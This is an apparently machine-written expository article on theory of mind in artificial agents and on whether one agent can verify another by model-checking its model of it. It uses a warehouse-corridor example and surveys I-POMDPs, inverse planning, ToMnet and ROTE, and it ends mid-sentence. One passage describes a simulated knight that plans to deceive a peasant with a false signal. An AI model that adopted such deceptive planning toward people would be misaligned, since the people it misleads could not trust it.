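# Theory of mind in artificial agents and whether one agent can model-check another

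## The question and the ideas it needs

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Many agents now work among agents that other people built, and to act sensibly they need some idea of what the others will do. Psychologists call the corresponding ability in people and animals theory of mind. Computer scientists developed model checking for a different problem. It tests by exhaustive search whether a system can ever break a stated rule. One agent might combine the two to verify another, by building a model of the other agent and then running a formal check on that model.

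Suppose robot A wants to drive through a narrow warehouse corridor with room for one machine. Robot B, which a different company built, may want to drive through it too. If both go in, they will meet in the middle and block each other. A cannot see B's program, so it can rely only on its beliefs that B has stopped at the entrance on earlier days, seems able to detect other robots, and is probably heading for the loading bay. A, the checking agent, has to decide whether its beliefs about B, the target agent, are good enough to justify driving in.

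### Theory of mind, belief and knowledge

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper about chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them can help predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff interpreted this to mean that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them.

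They conceded that this experiment could not rule out that Sarah had met similar problems in her own life and was just completing a familiar sequence. The same two possibilities exist for robot A. If A has only logged B's past movements, it can continue sequences it has seen but has little basis for predicting what B will do in a new situation. If A attributes to B a goal (reach the loading bay) and a belief (the corridor is free), it can work out what B would do in situations neither robot has met.

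Beliefs matter most when they are false, and the standard test of theory of mind in children uses a false belief. In the version Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child then has to predict where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and to reach it the child must combine Sally's desire for the marble with her false belief about where it is. Children under four or five typically answer that she will look in the box. Robot A could make the same mistake. Suppose B last looked at the corridor before A went in. If A reasons only from the fact that the corridor is occupied, it will wrongly predict that B will stay out, because B will act on its belief that the corridor is empty. Attributions of belief can also nest, as when A believes that B believes that A will give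 way.

A robot's belief can simply be a stored item of information that its program treats as true when it selects an action. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent's beliefs as its information about itself, other agents and its environment, which may be incomplete or incorrect. Knowledge, however, must be true, which epistemic logic, the formal language for what agents know and believe, expresses as K<sub>A</sub>φ → φ (if A knows φ, then φ is true). On the usual reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), A knows φ when φ is true in every situation that A's information leaves open. Suppose that everything A has observed fits equally well with B waiting at the entrance and with B driving straight in. Then A does not know that B will wait, even if A firmly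 believes it and B does wait, because A's information does not rule out B driving in.

### How model checking works

Researchers in the United States and France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. Three of them later shared a Turing Award for it, and their joint lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), defines a model as a finite set of states, a relation that fixes which states can follow which, and a list of the basic facts that hold in each state. One state may be designated as the start. A run is any path through the states that follows the relation. Every state has at least one successor, so runs never end.

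Here is a model that A might hold of B, covering the period after A has driven into the corridor.

| State | Is A in the corridor? | Is B in the corridor? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching (the start) | yes | no | Approaching, Waiting, Passing |
| Waiting | yes | no | Waiting, Passing |
| Passing | no | yes | Passing |
| Clash | yes | yes | Clash |

From Approaching, B may keep approaching, stop at the entrance, or go straight in if A has since left. Passing leads only to itself, because what B does after A has gone doesn't matter for this question.

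A also needs to state exactly what it wants to be sure of. Model checkers use temporal logic for this, a formal language for properties over time. Its basic operators are G ("always"), F ("at some time"), X ("at the next moment") and U ("until"). If *a* means "A is in the corridor" and *b* means "B is in the corridor", then G¬(*a* ∧ *b*) means that A and B are never in the corridor at the same time. Clarke and colleagues give a formula of the same shape for two computer processes that must never run a sensitive piece of code at the same time. Some temporal logics add operators for "in every future" and "in some future", which separate what B is bound to do from what B could do.

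The check is a search. The program starts from Approaching and collects every state it can reach in one step: Approaching, Waiting and Passing. It repeats this from each of those states, finds nothing new, and stops. It never reaches Clash, so the property holds in every run of the model. There are infinitely many runs, because B may wait for any number of moments, but the search can be exhaustive and short because there are only four states to visit.

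Suppose A learns something that makes it doubt B's patience, and adds an arrow to the model from Waiting to Clash. The search reaches Clash on its second round, and the program returns the path: Approaching, Waiting, Clash. This path is a counterexample, a specific run that breaks the property. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checking for this feature alone, since it shows an engineer where the fault lies. For A, it identifies the one belief that determines the result, which is whether B ever stops waiting. A could watch B for longer to find out, or let B go first.

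G¬(*a* ∧ *b*) is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens, and no single state can refute them. For example, F¬*a*, "at some time A is out of the corridor", fails even in the first model. The counterexample is a loop in which B reaches the entrance and both robots stay where they are for ever. The model permits this because A has put nothing into it about its own speed. To find such runs, many checkers build a second machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, then look for a run that both machines allow. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis illustrate this with a program that picks a number *x* from 1 to 4 and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is that *x* eventually equals 2, so the second machine accepts the runs in which *x* never equals 2. The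 program has no such run, so the requirement holds.

The number of states is the main practical obstacle. If each of *n* independent components has *m* states, the whole system may have *m*<sup>*n*</sup> states. Ten robots with four states each can have 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combined states, and Clarke and colleagues say that methods that list states one by one can handle around a million. More compact representations of sets of states raised that limit above 10<sup>20</sup> and later above 10<sup>120</sup> for some systems.

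### Predicting B, checking the model, verifying B

A could use its model of B to predict B's next step. B is at the entrance now, so A predicts that B will still be there a moment later. Such predictions can be right almost every time and still not prevent a collision. If B waits on 99 occasions out of 100 and A always predicts that B will wait, A will be right 99 times and the two will collide on the other occasion.

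A check of the model covers far more, because it establishes that no run, however long, puts both robots in the corridor. A can be as sure of this as of a piece of arithmetic. But the result is about the model, with its four states and seven arrows, and not about the robots themselves.

To verify B, A would have to establish the same property of the actual machine, with its motors, software and battery. The check does not do this, because it examines only A's model of B. Suppose B has a low-battery routine that overrides the rule about waiting and sends it to the charger by the shortest route, which runs through the corridor. A has never seen B run low, so its model has no state for this. The program searches the model without error and correctly reports that the property holds there, but B still enters the corridor without waiting when its battery runs low.

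In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis calls the missing ingredient faithfulness. A model is faithful when a checkable relation between it and the real system ensures that whatever one verifies of the model also holds of the system. Engineers can fairly easily generate an exact model of computer hardware from its circuit description, and he thinks this is probably why model checking succeeded there first. Software is harder because someone must first define precisely what the programming language means and then simplify. A is worse placed than either group of engineers, because they start from a design, whereas A starts from some observations of B's behavior and whatever it assumes about robots in general. RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* lecture slides include the general caveat that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

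The opposite error is also possible. If the real B would wait all day, the path through Clash exists only in A's model, and A stays out of the corridor for no reason. A can also be right by luck. Suppose a locked gate keeps B out whenever A is inside, but in A's model, B stays out because it habitually waits. The property is true of B and the check comes out positive, but the check gives A little reason to trust the conclusion, since the same model would have produced the same result with the gate open. In the terms used above, A has a true belief about B but not knowledge.

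Checking that A's beliefs are consistent does not show that they are true. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that run on large language models and write out their beliefs about their own position, their resources and their neighbours. The system translates these statements into logical facts and rules, and a logic solver called Clingo searches them for contradictions. When it finds one, the agent gets an explanation and a chance to revise. A check like this would catch A believing that B is both inside and outside the corridor, but it would accept a false belief that B always waits if none of A's other beliefs conflicted with it.

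### The designer and the agent in the corridor

Most work on verifying agents assumes that the checker is a designer who has written the agent's program and wants to be sure of it before anyone switches the agent on. The designer can often do without a separate model. Dennis and colleagues use a tool that explores the possible executions of the agent program itself, so the check applies to the code that will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same approach and notes that the check takes place off-line, where it does not slow the agent down. Speed would otherwise be a problem. Fisher and Dennis say these verifications take minutes or hours, compared with seconds for tools that work on a model.

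Even this designer gets a limited guarantee. Dennis and colleagues argue that no one can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with the real world around it. They therefore replace the property "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens", and test the agent's choices against every combination of information that could reach it. For example, B's manufacturer might prove that B never chooses to enter the corridor when it believes another robot is inside. If B's sensor misses A, B will still enter, and the proof will still be correct because it covers only what B chooses given its beliefs.

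An agent verifying a stranger has less access and less time than a designer does. Osman (2008), in *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, argues that traditional verification suits systems with a fixed specification and fits badly where agents join and leave at will and new kinds of interaction keep appearing. Other agents' internal specifications are also usually unavailable, for security and privacy among other reasons. Osman proposes a lightweight model checker that an agent can call at the time of the interaction, before it commits itself. ("Runtime verification" more often means monitoring the current run and reporting when it breaks a rule. In the corridor, such a monitor would report the clash as it happened.) If the check finds a problem, the designer can repair B, but A can only change its own plans, by waiting, taking another route or going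 in regardless.

The central question is under what conditions checking A's model of B justifies a conclusion about B itself. A wants to conclude, either outright or with a stated degree of confidence, that the real B will stay out while A is inside. The conditions might concern where the model came from, which property A checks, or whether B keeps behaving as it did when A formed its beliefs.

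## How an agent represents another agent's mind

The four-state table that A used for the corridor lists what B does and which step may follow which, but not what B believes or wants. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, call this kind of model sub-intentional. Their simplest example gives every action the same probability. Another, fictitious play, assumes that B draws its actions from a fixed distribution that A has to estimate. A finite-state controller is more powerful. It has a limited number of internal states, picks an action in each, and changes state according to what it observes.

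A finite-state controller is the easiest form of model to check because a model checker can search it directly. But like a log of B's past movements, it does not record why B waited at the first entrance to the corridor, so it does not help A in a new situation, such as a second entrance.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

A can include B's reasons in its model by treating B as a BDI agent, one that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An intention is what the agent actually pursues, which may be only part of what it wants. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces this design from Bratman's philosophical account of people as planners, through a logic by Rao and Georgeff, to programming frameworks that use the three notions as data structures. Theory of mind has no such standard design, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out, so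 A's builder must decide how to represent B's beliefs within A's.

*Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour* (Bosse, Memon and Treur, 2007) describes a prey animal that represents a predator's mind. The predator wants to eat the prey if it believes the prey is alone. If it has this desire and believes the prey is weak, it intends to kill it. If it has this intention and believes the prey is slow, it attacks. The prey is also a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, and it has beliefs about how the predator's states depend on each other, for instance that the attack depends on the intention and the intention on the desire. The prey wants the predator not to attack, so it works backwards along these dependencies to what the predator sees, which the prey can influence. It then calls for help, acts aggressively and runs, although by its own model any one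 of these would be enough to prevent the attack.

A checker could examine every combination of beliefs in a model like this. The predator's behavior depends on three yes-or-no beliefs, so there are eight combinations, and only one leads to an attack. Bosse and colleagues concede that their run of the successful prey omits the predator's opening steps, and that with those steps included the predator would kill the prey before it could react. A simulation shows only the runs that someone chose to simulate, but an exhaustive search that included those steps would return the early kill as a counterexample.

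In the corridor example, A could add to its model of B whether B believes the corridor is free or occupied. The four states become at most eight, including some in which B is wrong. The search can now find the run in which B sees that the corridor is free, A drives in, and B follows because it still believes the corridor is free. Checking properties that mention beliefs takes a richer logic, which a later section covers.

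### B as the solver of a decision problem

Someone has to write every BDI rule, and B will meet cases that no rule covers. A can instead assume that B has certain preferences and information, and that B does whatever best satisfies those preferences given that information. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of a set of states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations the agent may receive, the probability of each observation, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent cannot see the state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation.

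The standard illustration is the tiger game. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door scores 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1. The growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. A player who starts at even odds and hears one growl on the left assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than losing 1 by listening again. After a second growl on the left, the probability is about 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If only one move remains, the player should open a door once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

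B faces the same choice at the corridor entrance, with a collision in place of the tiger and the loading bay in place of the prize. With these payoffs and no time for another look, B would drive in when it is 95% sure that the corridor is empty. So even a perfectly rational B can violate the property "B never enters while A is inside", and A may have to check a weaker property, such as that the chance of a collision stays below some limit.

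### The interactive POMDP

An ordinary POMDP can represent a second agent only as noise. In a two-player tiger game, where the tiger moves at random whenever either player opens a door, A could assume that B opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn. A would then keep that assumption no matter what it heard B do.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds possible models of agent B to the states that agent A reasons about. Each interactive state is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is a state of the physical world and *m* is a possible model of B, and A assigns a probability to every such pair. The model may be sub-intentional or intentional. An intentional model assumes that B is rational and consists of B's beliefs and what they call its frame, which includes its actions, senses and preferences. The I-POMDP also assumes that A cannot observe B's model directly and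 can change it only by changing something that B observes.

B's beliefs may be about A, so the definition is built in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent's models of the other agent go up to level 1, and so on. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, counts orders of theory of mind in the same way. Zero-order reasoning is about facts of the world, and each higher order is about reasoning one order below.

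Suppose A takes action *x* and then observes *o*. Its new probability for the pair (*s*′, *m*′) is

b′(*s*′, *m*′) = β Σ<sub>*s*,*m*</sub> b(*s*, *m*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> Pr(*y* | *m*) · T(*s*, *x*, *y*, *s*′) · O<sub>A</sub>(*s*′, *x*, *y*, *o*) · Σ<sub>*z*</sub> O<sub>B</sub>(*s*′, *x*, *y*, *z*) · τ(*m*, *y*, *z*, *m*′)

Here *y* is B's action, *z* is B's observation, T gives the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, O<sub>A</sub> and O<sub>B</sub> give the probabilities of each agent's observations, and β makes the results add up to 1. The last factor, τ, is 1 if doing *y* and observing *z* changes B's model from *m* to *m*′, and 0 otherwise. B's frame stays fixed.

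In the two-player tiger game, each player hears growls as before and also hears, with 90% accuracy, whether the other player's door creaked. Suppose A has no idea where the tiger is and knows that B has no idea either. A listens. To predict B's action, A solves B's decision problem and finds that B will listen too, so the tiger stays put. A then works out what B might hear. A growl on the left would take B's probability for "left" to 0.85, and a growl on the right would take it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, B has an 85% chance of hearing it there, so A gives probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the pair "tiger on the left, B at 0.85". Finally, A updates these probabilities using its own observation, a growl on the left and no creak.

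| Tiger | B's probability for "left" | A's probability before its own observation | A's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

A now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It also believes with probability 0.745 that B suspects the tiger is there, although A has not observed what B heard.

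This improves A's predictions. In a three-step game, if A starts with no information about B's beliefs and then hears one growl on the left and no creak, it predicts with probability 0.966 that B will listen next. The noise model's prediction stays at 0.8. A creak also becomes informative, because it means the tiger has probably moved and A should discard the earlier growls. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that the I-POMDP earned no more than the noise model in a one-step game, but earned more in two- and three-step games.

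B is harder to check than the predator because its probability for "left" can be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves no finite list of states to search. For a game of fixed length, A can first solve B's problem. The solution is a policy graph that prescribes an action for each sequence of observations, and a checker can search this graph because it is a finite-state controller. But solving B's problem takes a lot of computation even for short games, and no algorithm can solve every game that never ends. The rationality assumption also limits what the check covers, because the formula splits Pr(*y* | *m*) equally among B's best actions and gives every other action probability zero. The model therefore contains no run in which B blunders, so A cannot find one by searching it.

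### What each level costs, and why the levels stop

If A considers at most *M* models at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that reasoning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*<sup>*l*</sup> ordinary POMDPs. If *M* = 10, A solves ten models of B at level 1 and then its own problem, for a total of 11. At level 2, each of the ten models of B contains ten models of A, so the total is 111. The total rises to 1,111 at level 3 and 11,111 at level 4. At one second per problem, A would need 11 seconds at level 1 and about three hours at level 4.

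Recent systems avoid the full computation in ways that affect what a checker can verify. *AutoToM* (2025) draws a single sample from the beliefs at each level and follows only that branch, so a check that found no fault would not cover the other branches. *NestRL* (2026) replaces the explicit update with a learned vector that summarises the interaction so far. A checker would need a further method to translate that vector into a statement such as "B believes the corridor is free". A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents all the agents' beliefs as one point in a geometric space instead of nesting them.

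*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the levels but removes the branching. A level-0 agent acts at random or by a simple rule, and an agent at each higher level plays its best response to the level below. A assumes that B's level follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and that λ has a Gamma prior with parameters *a* and *b*. After *m* rounds in which B played at levels *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>*m*</sub>, the new estimate of λ is (*a* + Σ*k*) / (*b* + *m*). With *a* = *b* = 2, the estimate starts at 1, and if B plays at levels 2, 2 and 1, it rises to 7/5, or 1.4. Reaching level 4 requires solving about four decision problems, all of the easier kind in which the agent sees the current state. In a second version, each agent responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. This version needs an approximation, and A has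 to solve the problems again after every update.

This suits a checker well because the strategy at each level is a fixed rule from states to actions. Once A has also fixed its own strategy, the warehouse becomes a Markov chain, which probabilistic model checkers can analyse. In Zhu and colleagues' version, however, B responds to the actual state of the environment, so it cannot act on an out-of-date belief that the corridor is free. A also has to work out which level B played at, which is hard when two levels lead to the same action. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

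However little computation each level takes, A has to stop at some level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi observe that models with infinitely nested beliefs correspond to functions that no program can compute. An agent with no limit on its rationality would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. In practice, a level-2 A can represent B only up to level 1. If the real B reasons more deeply than that, A's intentional models do not include the true one, and A may fail to predict what B does. A later section covers agents that model each other without end.

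### What each further level gains

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind play each other at four competitive games to measure the benefit of each order. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. The fourth, Limited Bidding, gives each player five numbered tokens to spend over five rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, a first-order agent beat a zero-order one on average if it learned at more than a minimal speed, and a second-order agent beat a first-order one by slightly less. A third-order agent had only a small edge over a second-order one. At fourth order the edge disappeared, and whichever player learned faster tended to win.

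Giving the players five actions instead of three did not change this pattern. De Weerd and colleagues attribute it to the weaker player. When a second-order agent faces a third-order one, all its predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and switches to simpler play. Its opponent adapts, the old predictions start to work again, and the cycle repeats. The second-order agent changes strategy too often for the third-order agent to adapt in time. The same group's *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) found a similar levelling-off above second order among agents that trade with each other.

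Some evidence also suggests that a second-order model helps when B is a person. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a sorting rule by placing cards in two bins. The learner used an I-POMDP to track what the teacher thought the learner had understood. It considered several models of the teacher, some with built-in biases such as a tendency to look for confirmation, and gave more probability to those that predicted the teacher's choices. When it detected a misunderstanding, it told the teacher what it thought the rule was (for example, that shape decides the bin) and named another possibility it had not ruled out. To keep the computation manageable, Callaghan and colleagues only updated the learner's beliefs and did not solve the I-POMDP for a best plan.

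Thirty participants each taught this second-order learner and two others that had no model of the teacher. After two-part feedback, they chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others, and they rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others). Which learner they taught had only a marginally significant effect on the number of cards they needed, and they were no more confident in the second-order learner. The task was simple and the learner accounted for only two biases, so the study supports modelling a person's mistakes about the agent but doesn't show that A could list all the mistakes a person might make.

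### Applying rules or running one's own reasoning

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people understand each other. According to theory-theory, people apply general rules about minds, such as that someone who wants a thing and sees a way to get it will usually try. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's position and run their own decision-making from there. Artificial agents can use either approach. The prey agent built by Bosse and colleagues uses theory-theory, with explicit rules about how a predator's beliefs lead to an attack. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes a planner closer to simulation. It works out what the other agent would choose given the beliefs and goals it attributes to that agent, then updates those beliefs as the other agent would. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *Modeling agents with a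 theory of mind*, implemented both approaches for virtual characters in training exercises and favoured simulation. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014) describes an agent for practice job interviews that combines the two, running commonsense rules and attributed beliefs through its own inference engine.

The choice is less clear for verification. A designer can inspect rules one at a time, and a checker can expand them into states. Simulation means A needs no rules about B, but it assumes that B reasons as A does, and any fault in A's planner becomes a fault in its model of B. The game-playing agents of de Weerd and colleagues made a mild version of this assumption, that their opponent learned at the same speed as they did. The assumption did little harm to their play in plain rock-paper-scissors, but first-order agents did noticeably better in Limited Bidding when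 it was true.

In *Computing Social Behaviours Using Agent Models*, Felli, Miller and colleagues (2015) get around the problem by giving A a separate finite-state machine for each agent, whose states are sets of beliefs. In what they call stereotypical reasoning, A uses only its own machine and applies a general rule about B, for example that peasants scare easily. In empathetic reasoning, A extracts the beliefs it attributes to B, runs its machine for B from those beliefs, and writes the result back into its own beliefs. The machine for B may have different rules from A's own, or less memory.

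One example is a hunt for a monster that one hunter can kill while it sleeps, but that two must attack if it is awake. The Black Knight can see whether the monster is awake and has agreed to signal this by whistle to a peasant, who has mistaken him for the honourable White Knight. If the Black Knight has no model of the peasant, he has no plan that guarantees a kill, because the peasant may freeze on hearing that the monster is awake. With a first-order model, he can guarantee a kill by attacking a sleeping monster alone and, if the monster is awake, signalling that it is asleep so that the peasant joins in. With a second-order model, he also considers what the peasant expects of him. The White Knight would not ask for help with a sleeping monster, so the false signal can reveal the deception.

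The same plan passes at one level and fails at the next. De Weerd and colleagues measured average scores, but an extra level that hardly changes the average may still add a run that violates a property. Felli and colleagues describe the knight's options as sets of runs, which model checkers search, but they left the formal verification of such strategies to future work.

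## How a model of another agent is learned from its behaviour

Bosse and colleagues wrote the prey's rules about predators by hand, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents start with a set of possible models of the other player. Robot A has neither for B, only a log of where B went and what was around B at the time. The three main ways to turn such a log into a model differ a lot in how much work they leave for a model checker.

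### Inverse planning

A planner takes goals and beliefs and produces actions. Inverse planning goes backwards. A assumes that B plans more or less sensibly, then looks for the goals and beliefs that would make B's actions sensible. For a goal *g*, a belief *b* and an observed action *a*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *b*) · P(*g*, *b*)

The last factor is the probability that A gave to this goal and belief beforehand. The factor before it is the probability that an agent with this goal and belief would do *a*. The sign ∝ means that A rescales the results to add up to 1.

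To calculate P(*a* | *g*, *b*), A needs an assumption about how well B plans. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one for simulated pedestrians: the probability of a move is proportional to e<sup>−β*d*</sup>, where *d* is the remaining distance to the goal after the move. The number β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent wanders at random, and at a very high β it always takes the shortest route.

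Suppose B reaches a junction between the corridor and a long aisle. It wants either the loading bay or the charger, which has a turn-off on the aisle, and it believes either that the corridor is free or that it is occupied. Each wrong turn adds two steps. If β is 0.69, B is four times as likely to turn the right way as the wrong way. A sees B take the aisle and then drive past the charger's turn-off.

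| B's goal | B's belief about the corridor | Probability at the start | Chance of taking the aisle | After B takes the aisle | After B passes the turn-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bay | free | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| bay | occupied | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| charger | free | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| charger | occupied | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

B's first move makes the charger the more likely goal (0.52, up from 0.30), and its second makes the bay more likely again (0.79). A's probability that B thinks the corridor is occupied has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.44. But the top two rows are now tied, so A cannot tell whether B thinks the corridor is occupied or thinks it is free and took a wrong turn.

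A person or a program has to supply the list of goals and beliefs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a programming language, memo, in which a modeller writes down who chooses what and who observes what. In one example, Zoe meets Ali at a bar, and the program calculates how much this should raise her estimate of the probability that Ali works nearby. *AutoToM* uses a language model to do the modelling, including proposing a few values for each goal or belief and estimating the probabilities. The system starts with as few variables as it can, and if the answer is still too uncertain, it adds a belief, a goal or an earlier moment. It averaged 80.9% correct on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, while GPT-4o, the 2024 language model it uses, averaged 63.4% on its own. The system sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable, which leaves the same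 kind of gap in the model as B's low-battery routine did.

### A network trained on many agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) used a neural network, ToMnet, instead of a hand-written planner. They trained it to predict the behaviour of many different agents in small grid mazes. One part of ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that describes the agent's character. Another part uses the current episode to produce a second list, which describes the agent's present state of mind. The last part uses both lists and the current state of the maze to predict what the agent will do next. After training, ToMnet can model a new agent from a handful of episodes.

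The best-known experiment recreates the Sally and Ann test. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction saw its favourite object, but had to visit another square before collecting it. When the agent reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. If it could see the swap, it became much less likely to return to the object's old location. If it couldn't, it went back as before. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including the swaps the agent missed, and still predicted both patterns correctly, even when its training had included no swaps. However, it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent slightly.

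ToMnet can predict behaviour that rests on a false belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on the agents' own belief reports to get it to output the beliefs themselves. They doubt that this would scale, since an observer outside a simulation rarely has such reports. ToMnet's predictions were also best for the kinds of agent it had trained on. If B comes from a manufacturer whose robots behave unlike any in the training set, A starts with the wrong expectations.

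The lists of numbers are also hard to interpret. For the more complex agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no structure in them until they added a penalty that limited how much information the character list could carry. The numbers then separated agents by eyesight and favourite object. They also revealed two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls to the left and one that followed them to the right.

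Doering and colleagues design their network to represent beliefs and desires separately. For each of 24 places, it must output the probability that the pedestrian believes the place is open, along with a separate set of probabilities for what the pedestrian wants. It then predicts the destination from only these two outputs and the current path. If a user marks a café as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the café becomes a less likely destination, though the effect on the other predictions is less clear-cut. This network was also trained on the pedestrian's actual beliefs and desires, which only a simulator could provide.

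### Programs as models

People often predict what others will do without thinking about their beliefs. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing expects them to walk to the other side, and doesn't need to know where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with ROTE, a method that represents an agent as a short Python program.

ROTE gives a language model the log of what the agent saw and did, and the language model writes up to 30 programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. A program's starting weight is the probability the language model gave its text. For every logged action, ROTE multiplies this weight by 1 − ε if the program would have done the same, and by ε divided by the number of other actions if it would not. The noise term ε keeps one slip by the agent from eliminating an otherwise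 good program. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a match multiplies the weight by 0.9 and a miss by 0.02, so a miss leaves a program with 1/45 of the weight a match would have. A program that misses three actions out of twenty ends up with about 1/2,000 of the weight of one that misses a single action, if both started with the same weight. ROTE replaces programs that do very badly and predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the rest.

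Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move around coloured blocks. Ten hand-written scripts controlled some of the agents, and people controlled others after being told what each script should do. A second test used Partnr, a household simulator in which language models do chores, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use next. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the best version of each method.

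| Task | ROTE | Language model alone | *AutoToM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| People, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Household agents, next tool | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the agent's actions directly. Its programs lost some accuracy in new layouts, but they carried over better than the other methods did. On average, ROTE predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did, though it was better at predicting repetitive routines and worse at predicting purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

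The comparison with *AutoToM* is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. Jha and colleagues ran AutoToM on three small language models, and with two of them it scored zero on every task, which suggests that those models could not operate the method at all. ROTE itself got two out of three of the human players' later moves wrong, a modest result for anyone who wants to rely on its predictions.

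### What a checker can do with each model

ROTE's output, a program, is the most convenient for a model checker. One program that Jha and colleagues print has three internal states (idle, move and interact). It rules out moves into walls or squares occupied by another agent, then picks at random from the remaining moves. A model checker could search a finite version of this program for a run in which two agents share a square. If both agents move at once, the checker would find such a run quickly, because the program uses only the other agents' current positions, so two agents can pick the same empty square. Jha and colleagues do not check the programs' properties and use them only for prediction.

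A could check every candidate program and add up the weights of those that pass. If the total were 0.9, A could be 90% confident in the property, provided that the true program, or one that behaves like it, is on the list. Python programs can have unlimited memory, so checking is easier if the language model writes explicit finite-state machines instead. These seem to suit purposeful agents less well, however. Jha and colleagues found that they worked about as well as free-form code for the scripted agents, but with the same language model they cut accuracy on the household agents from 0.54 to 0.44.

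Inverse planning gives A a distribution over goals and beliefs. To turn this into a model that a checker can search, A must run the assumed planner for each row of its table to find out what B would do in each state. In a small warehouse this produces four weighted Markov chains. ToMnet is the hardest to use because it describes B as a list of unlabelled real numbers, which must be translated for a checker, like the learned vector in *NestRL*.

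Noise makes model checking harder on all three routes. Under the rule with β, every available move has some probability, however small, so the property "B never enters while A is inside" fails in every model of this kind that lets B reach the entrance. ToMnet's predicted probabilities have the same effect. As with the B that drove in when it was 95% sure, A can instead check that the probability of a clash stays below a limit. With ROTE, A can also leave out ε and check the program alone, but the result then holds only for a B that never deviates from the program.

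### Different minds, same behaviour

The tie between a belief and a wrong turn in A's table is a small case of a general problem. Suppose that B waits at the entrance on 80% of the occasions when A is inside. Under the rule with β, two descriptions fit equally well:

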